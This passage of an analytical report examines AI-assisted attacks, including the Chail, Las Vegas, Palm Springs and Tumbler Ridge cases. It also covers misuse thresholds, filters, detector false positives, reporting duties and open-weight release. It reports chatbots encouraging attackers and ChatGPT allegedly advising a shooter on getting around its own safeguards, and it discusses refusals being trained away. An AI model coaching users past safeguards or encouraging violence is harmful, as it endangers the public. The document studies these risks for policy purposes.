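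Chail's case is the best-documented example of a chatbot encouraging an attacker, but it is also the best evidence that a chatbot helped to stop an attack. Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he was not a killer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan, though Chail gave that account two months after his arrest, while in a psychiatric hospital, and may have had other reasons.

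The chatbot, Sarai, added almost nothing to what Chail could do. He bought the crossbow and a ladder online, and apart from reassurance, Sarai's only recorded contribution to the planning was telling him that his target would be at a castle. A human friend could also have encouraged him. However, Chail wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and a friend who heard the same confessions could have called the police.

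### Las Vegas and Palm Springs, 2025

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Police initially reported minor injuries to seven people. *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about targets, ammunition and the law on fireworks.

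In Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), the local sheriff calls the use of AI a "game-changer" and says this is the first case he knows of in the United States in which ChatGPT helped someone build a device. "Game-changer" is too strong a word for the questions that police described. A soldier with Livelsberger's training probably already knew much of the subject, and an ordinary web search could have answered at least some of the questions.

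Police have disclosed nothing to suggest that ChatGPT gave Livelsberger the idea or urged him on. In his notes, he called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country, and wrote of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. His writings indicated that he did not intend to kill anyone else, according to NBC10 Boston's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used generative AI*. His grievances seem to have come from his own life, but it is unclear when he decided to act. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, reports that the Defense Department classified his manifesto a week after the attack, which ended the local police investigation.

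The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, has a clearer timeline. The bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, died in the explosion. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, he believed nobody should be born without their consent and that it was best not to exist. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with sending Bartkus large quantities of chemicals for making explosives.

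Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched explosives three days before Park came to stay with him in January, almost four months before the attack. The two men then experimented in a garage. They had met in fringe online forums through their shared beliefs (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). According to The Blaze, a partisan outlet, the criminal complaint alleges that Park had been buying the chemicals since October 2022 and kept written instructions at home.

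If the complaint is accurate, Bartkus got neither his beliefs nor his accomplice from the chatbot, and Park could have told him much of what he asked it. The AI may have saved him time or helped him understand what Park brought. Bartkus probably formed his intent before the search, since Park had begun sending him chemicals by about then. No court had tested the complaint's allegations when the department published them.

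### Tumbler Ridge, 2026

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that months before the attack, OpenAI's staff had considered alerting the authorities about her.

Mother Jones (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged her ChatGPT conversations about scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account, and the attack came eight months later. OpenAI has confirmed these events, but they do not show whether the conversations made the attack more likely.

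Lawyers for victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting argue that ChatGPT induced the shooter to act, an allegation made in 30 new lawsuits that The Guardian (2026) reported in September. The same month, Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine also reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards. If so, ChatGPT helped her past a refusal that should have discouraged her.

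The evidence improved in December, when OpenAI lost its bid to keep the logs secret. The Canadian Press' *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (2026) reports that documents filed in the lawsuits reveal details of the conversations. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that an amended lawsuit alleges ChatGPT helped with making a gun accessory and wrote elaborate scenarios of mass shootings.

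Logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but showing that it induced the attack requires evidence of what Van Rootselaar would have done without it. Her interest in violence may have come first. Documents released in the summer describe her as "obsessed" with guns, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. She could have been obsessed without planning an attack, and a chatbot that will write violent scenarios at any hour might help turn an obsession into a plan. It could equally be that she already intended violence and the conversations recorded that intention. Police have been reviewing her devices and online activity, which might show what she wanted before she first raised the subject with ChatGPT.

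She could have found information about guns elsewhere, and violent online forums would have given her an audience. But a chatbot answers immediately, adapts each scenario to the user's wishes, and involves no other users who might object or report her. The ban in June removed one account, and nobody can tell whether it delayed her.

Mother Jones also discusses ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University. Florida has since sued OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that several states have subpoenaed the company about the safety of its users. Such cases may make more logs public, but their claims about causes are still allegations.

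### Whether the effect is real

No one has established that AI created the wish to do harm in any of the four attacks. The court record shows that Chail already intended harm when a chatbot encouraged him. Bartkus probably also formed his intent before using AI, and Livelsberger may have. For Van Rootselaar, the order is unknown. Her case could turn out to be the strongest evidence of a chatbot making someone more willing to kill, or it could show only that she confided in one.

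These attacks are little help in testing whether people act because they expect to escape punishment, since three of the attackers died and Chail expected to die. That expectation matters more for fraudsters and hackers, such as the hacktivist who worked through stolen credentials. Using AI also leaves evidence, and investigators recovered records of it in all four attacks. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record with a company.

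More cases like these will not settle the question. If half of all adults use chatbots, about half of all attackers will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on violence. People whom a chatbot talked out of an attack also never appear in court or police files. Chail's change of mind is on record only because he had already reached the castle. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with different access to chatbots. Attacks are so rare that the comparison would need an enormous number of people, so experiments on lesser harms may remain the best evidence for some time.

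An analyst can meanwhile allow for AI making people either more or less willing to do harm. In the earlier worked example, a better model raised the expected toll from 5 deaths a year to 40, and the toll would be 80 if the model also doubled the number of people who wanted to kill. If it dissuaded half of the attackers, the toll would be 20. It would have to dissuade seven in eight to bring the toll back to 5, and there is no evidence that chatbots have an effect anywhere near that large.

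## Reducing the risk by acting on capability, access or intent

Developers and governments can withhold a dangerous capability, restrict who can use it, find or deter people who want to do harm, or make the targets harder to damage. Each measure lowers a different factor in the estimate of expected harm, and each has drawbacks for people who mean no harm. The table shows the effect of each measure alone on the earlier worked example, in which a better model raised the expected toll from 5 deaths a year to 40.

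| Remedy | What falls | Deaths a year | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40 | None |
| Withhold the model | The uplift from AI | 5 | Everyone loses the model's benefits |
| Restrict access, so that one attacker in five gets through | The share of attackers who get the uplift | 12 | Identity checks, delays and refusals of harmless requests |
| Deter or stop half of the attackers | The number of attackers | 20 | Monitoring and false accusations |
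| Strengthen targets, so that each successful attack kills half as many people | The damage per success | 20 | Higher prices, slower orders and more security checks |

The sizes of these effects are invented, so the table can't show which remedy is best. But withholding a model or restricting access can prevent at most the 35 deaths that AI adds, while deterrence and stronger targets also prevent some of the 5 that would happen without AI. Combining restricted access with half as many attackers and half the damage would reduce deaths to 12 × ½ × ½ = 3, which is fewer than before the model existed.

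### When to withhold a capability

Withholding a capability works best while nobody else has it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled companies. A developer can also try to remove a capability, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. But training a model on less information about viruses also makes it less useful to someone designing a vaccine.

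Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Thresholds for biological weapons usually assume that the attacker intends harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts by observing that people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, for known or unknown reasons. The company then considers whether a model could make such novices as capable as experts at producing a known weapon.

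Companies take this approach partly because they can test a model before release but cannot count the people who would misuse it. Governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges. The assumption is also reasonable for a product with many millions of users when a single attack could be catastrophic. However, a company can't use a threshold that ignores the number of attackers to work out how many lives a safeguard would save, or whether the benefit justifies the burden on researchers.

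Novices get the most attention because AI could add so much to their abilities, but Anthropic also considers better-resourced teams, including experts, who might create new weapons. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help such teams, and the only measure it listed against this threat was to keep monitoring the model's abilities. By September, Anthropic could no longer say this about its newest models. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology, so its safeguards now cover more than what a novice might do.

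A company can also act before a model clearly crosses a threshold. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people using it wrote attack plans that scored 2.53 times as high as plans written with only the internet. That ratio was below the company's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. This precaution is sensible when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it burdens legitimate users with safeguards against a danger that nobody has established.

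### What the cyber thresholds measure

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks that companies had published by January 2026. Unlike the biological thresholds, many of these cover skilled attackers.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically finds and exploits useful flaws | Not specified |
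| Google | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Highly skilled |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Meaningfully helps with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill |
| Amazon | Lets the attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their use | Medium skill |
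| Meta | Automatically breaks into a well-protected company network, exploits critical flaws before defenders fix them, or runs long scams | Highly skilled |
| Magic | Cuts the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | Expert |

At that time, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyberattacks, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold. Companies also revise these documents. Anthropic had replaced its policy by February. Its first risk report under the new version covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no section on cyberattacks by users.

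Jackson and colleagues criticise the thresholds for focusing on new and spectacular attacks. Meta's threshold, for example, describes an intrusion into a fully updated network. The automated system that Google found in November attacked computers that lacked updates, so AI can do real damage well before it reaches that threshold.

Jackson and colleagues also object to vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which let a company decide after the fact whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many thresholds don't specify whether the test covers the model alone or the model used by an expert. A few contain numbers. Magic requires a tenfold fall in cost, and Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity but later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

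Another criticism is that the thresholds are cut-offs. A model just below a threshold counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although their risks are almost the same. Jackson and colleagues would instead use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those leading to it. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing the messages are, how many the attacker sends and how many the victims' filters stop. Analysts could update the probabilities as evidence arrives and set the threshold on the resulting risk.

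This would bring defenders and attackers into the estimate, but it would also require knowing how many people will try, which companies don't know. An outsider can check a cut-off on a published test much more easily than a probability built from expert guesses. A good compromise would be to use the network to set the cut-off, and then hold the company to it.

### Filters and exemptions

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold while restricting what most people can do with it. Anthropic runs filters that scan requests and answers as they appear and block information needed to make certain weapons. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for finding a new, general way past the filters, and more than 100 take part each month.

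Some legitimate users need the blocked information, so Anthropic exempts them after checking them manually. In February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had one. Users of a separate government version need an American security clearance. In November 2025, Anthropic began granting exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations, which reduces access further but adds paperwork. Scientists at small or poor institutions may find it hardest to get an exemption.

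European law also focuses on the companies that make the models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out what this involves and lists risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse et al. think model developers have the most influence over misuse because they decide when to release a capability and who can use it.

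Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual safeguards will work as well for agents. A filter can recognise a request for instructions to make an illegal weapon. It does much worse when the harm comes from a long series of actions that each look harmless, as in the romance frauds that commercial filters failed to detect. Outside evaluators examine a model only at set intervals, so they can also overlook misuse that develops over weeks.

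### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the philosopher Friederich's argument that a future system more capable than any human would serve even a malicious user if it were aligned with that user. An aligned system pursues the goals of some person or group, who can use it against everyone else if nobody else's interests count. A misaligned system would be dangerous in other ways, but a person could hardly use it for a long and complicated plot, because it would not follow the plan.

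One reply is that developers can align a system with more than its user's wishes. A system that gave weight to the interests of everyone it might affect would refuse to help one person harm another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that their argument fails if alignment is defined this way. Developers already partly do this by training chatbots to be harmless as well as helpful. Claude, for example, refused a Russian operator's request to name real people as militants.

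A model's refusals may not hold in practice. Training methods that teach a model to refuse harmful requests can also teach it to obey them, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. People with access to a model's parameters can therefore change its goals, as those who alter open-weight models already do. Companies also have a commercial reason to make systems obedient, because customers don't want an assistant that resists them.

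Another difficulty is that safety researchers want developers to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a system that firmly resists misuse may also resist correction. If it instead accepts any new goal, it will accept harmful ones. Developers could try to let only authorised people make corrections, but those people may be the malicious ones, as in the coup scenarios. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put more weight on measures that should reduce both misuse and misalignment, such as slowing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and checking customers' identities.

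Refusals also depend on recognising a harmful aim, which is very difficult when the same work could serve a good one.

### Five biological research cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

| Research | Possible benefit | Reason for concern | What happened |
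|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads and evades immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The researchers planned to do the work at a military institute | Filters blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Early warning of dangerous natural strains | The work could create a virus able to cause a pandemic, and an accident could release it | Filters confined the researcher to weaker models, whose help was mostly clerical |
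| Genes that help the smallpox family of viruses evade immunity | Ways to weaken these viruses | The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen them | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to design new ones | Painkillers and antidepressants | The software could also design paralysing agents | The work went largely unblocked |
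| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | New medicines | The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports | The work went largely unblocked |

Anthropic could not determine whether any of these scientists wanted to cause harm. All of them hid their locations, but Anthropic does not offer Claude where they worked, so anyone there had to do the same to use it for any purpose. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, although a researcher might also be vague to protect unpublished work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

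Even knowing exactly what the scientists intend might not be enough to judge the risk of misuse. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. In such a programme, the person asking an AI system for help may have no harmful intent, even though the people who commissioned the work do.

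Filtering for openly stated intent is also of limited use, because it will catch the weakest attackers most often. Anthropic observes that people who state a harmful aim tend to be unsophisticated, since capable attackers know that companies are looking for them and describe their work in harmless terms.

The chikungunya case also shows how hard it is to cut off someone's access. The researchers used an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it in May 2026 and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The platform could also send refused requests to other companies' models. Filters worked better in the bird flu case, where they kept the best models from helping with the research, although they did not stop it.

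### Why most flagged users are innocent

Malicious users are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 100 people. A detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 malicious people and 99,999 innocent ones:

chance that a flagged user is malicious = 99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) = 0.1%.

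Only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct. Catching every malicious user would barely change this. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

How much these errors matter depends on what the company does with a flag. Refusing to answer a dangerous question may be acceptable even if 999 of the 1,000 people who ask it are harmless, as long as few of them need the answer. Closing 1,000 accounts to stop one attacker is much harder to justify.

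A detector's flags are more often right where malicious users are more common. If 1 in 100 people asking for help with the most dangerous laboratory work were malicious, half of the same detector's flags would be right. This is a good reason to keep filters narrow. Human review also helps, but only if the reviewer uses different evidence. If the software flags a legitimate virologist's work, a reviewer who reads the same conversation will probably flag it too.

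Anthropic concludes from the five cases that a filter cannot both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harm, because nobody can reliably infer intent from highly technical work. It argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to combine filters on the most dangerous content with trusted-user programmes, which check who people are and where they work. The company would also need to keep records of what users do to detect misuse later.

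Such a programme reduces the risk even if it is no better at identifying malicious users, because it gives the capability to far fewer people. If 10,000 vetted scientists were as likely to be malicious as other users, we would expect 0.1 of them to be malicious, compared with 100 of all 10 million users. If trained biologists were ten times as likely to be malicious, which is the ratio Righetti assumes for attempts at biological attacks, the expected number would be 1.

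But the people admitted would also be unusually able to use the help. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters would probably have passed any credential check. Everyone in Anthropic's five cases was a working scientist too. A programme could exclude them only by judging their institutions or governments, which would also shut out colleagues doing harmless research.

### Whether companies should report dangerous users

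Companies that find a dangerous user can close the account, tell the police or do both. OpenAI closed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker but did not tell the police, while Anthropic shares what it finds with the authorities when it considers this appropriate. A legal duty to report would replace this discretion with a common rule.

The rule would have to specify how much evidence is enough to require a report. If the company in the example had to report every flag, the police would receive about 100,000 reports, of which 99 would concern malicious users. Suppose human reviewers first checked the flags against independent evidence and forwarded 90% of the malicious users and 1% of the innocent ones. The police would then receive about 1,090 reports, of which 89, or 8%, would concern malicious users. The police could investigate that many, but about 1,000 innocent people would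 come under suspicion.

Penalties would also affect what companies report. A company that could be fined for missing an attacker, but not for reporting an innocent person, would have good reason to report almost anyone. People with violent thoughts might then stop confiding in chatbots, including those a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help. Requiring strong evidence before a report would avoid much of this harm but miss more attackers. A workable duty to report might require a credible threat and a human review. It might leave out OpenAI's requirement that the attack be imminent, since the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account.

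According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 obliges developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk that trigger safeguards and disclosure. This kind of disclosure differs from reporting a person because it informs the public about a model's abilities without naming anyone who uses it.

### Protecting targets

Stronger defences reduce harm without anyone having to identify the attacker. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous germs, and in 2025 Anthropic welcomed American plans to strengthen this screening. Screening works whichever AI model the attacker used, or if they used none. However, legitimate laboratories face higher prices, more paperwork and delayed orders.

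Cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have removed obstacles that once protected the public, a trend Anthropic considers dangerous in itself. Screening counteracts this trend, but the company thinks robust defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software maker can release a fix within hours, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. This is one reason to restrict access more tightly in biology than in computing.

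### When access cannot be withdrawn

Most of these remedies are unavailable for open-weight models. If a company discovered after a month that the better model in the worked example was dangerous, it could withdraw a hosted version after about 3 added deaths. An open-weight version would continue to cause 35 added deaths a year until defences improved. Open-weight release therefore calls for a wider safety margin.

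The strongest open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a closed model can therefore keep a new capability from most attackers for only a limited time, during which defenders can fix software or set up screening. That time may be shorter if other developers copy the closed model. Anthropic has detected campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It saw no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use, so limiting access may also slow competitors.

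Supporters of open release often argue from marginal risk, which is the harm a new model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing ones. If available models raise the toll in the worked example to 38 deaths a year, publishing one that raises it to 40 adds only 2. This is the right comparison for a single release decision, provided that attackers can use the existing models.

The argument that a new model adds little risk beyond existing ones becomes dangerous when every developer applies it in turn. Suppose each new model raises yearly deaths from misuse by only 20%. Starting from 5 deaths a year, the toll after 12 releases would be 5 × 1.2¹² ≈ 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing models only with earlier AI can make intolerable risks seem normal, so they also want comparisons with what people can do without AI. Anthropic reports both its own marginal risk and the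 risk if every developer had similar models and practices, which is a reasonable way to track the total.

Releasing models openly also has safety benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that independent researchers with little money can study published models, and that letting only a few people control the best systems increases the danger that someone will use them to seize power. A sensible policy would therefore allow open release of most models and withhold only those whose capabilities could cause severe harm before defenders can respond.

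### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause restricts access but does not remove the capability, so Anthropic still has to protect its unreleased models from theft and insider misuse.

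Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which postpones a capability. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Amodei wants the time to improve security and alignment.

The benefit of the release pause depends on what other developers do. In the worked example, holding the better model back for three months would prevent about 9 deaths if attackers had no substitute, but none if they could get the same help from a competitor. Even then, legitimate users would have to wait or switch to that competitor. The pause may be worth more if Anthropic's next model is well ahead of the others, or if competitors follow its example.

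Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and instead proposes legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law would bind competitors too, so attackers and customers would find it harder to switch to a less careful company. It would not bind developers in countries that did not adopt it, and regulators would need much more precise thresholds than most that AI companies have written for themselves.
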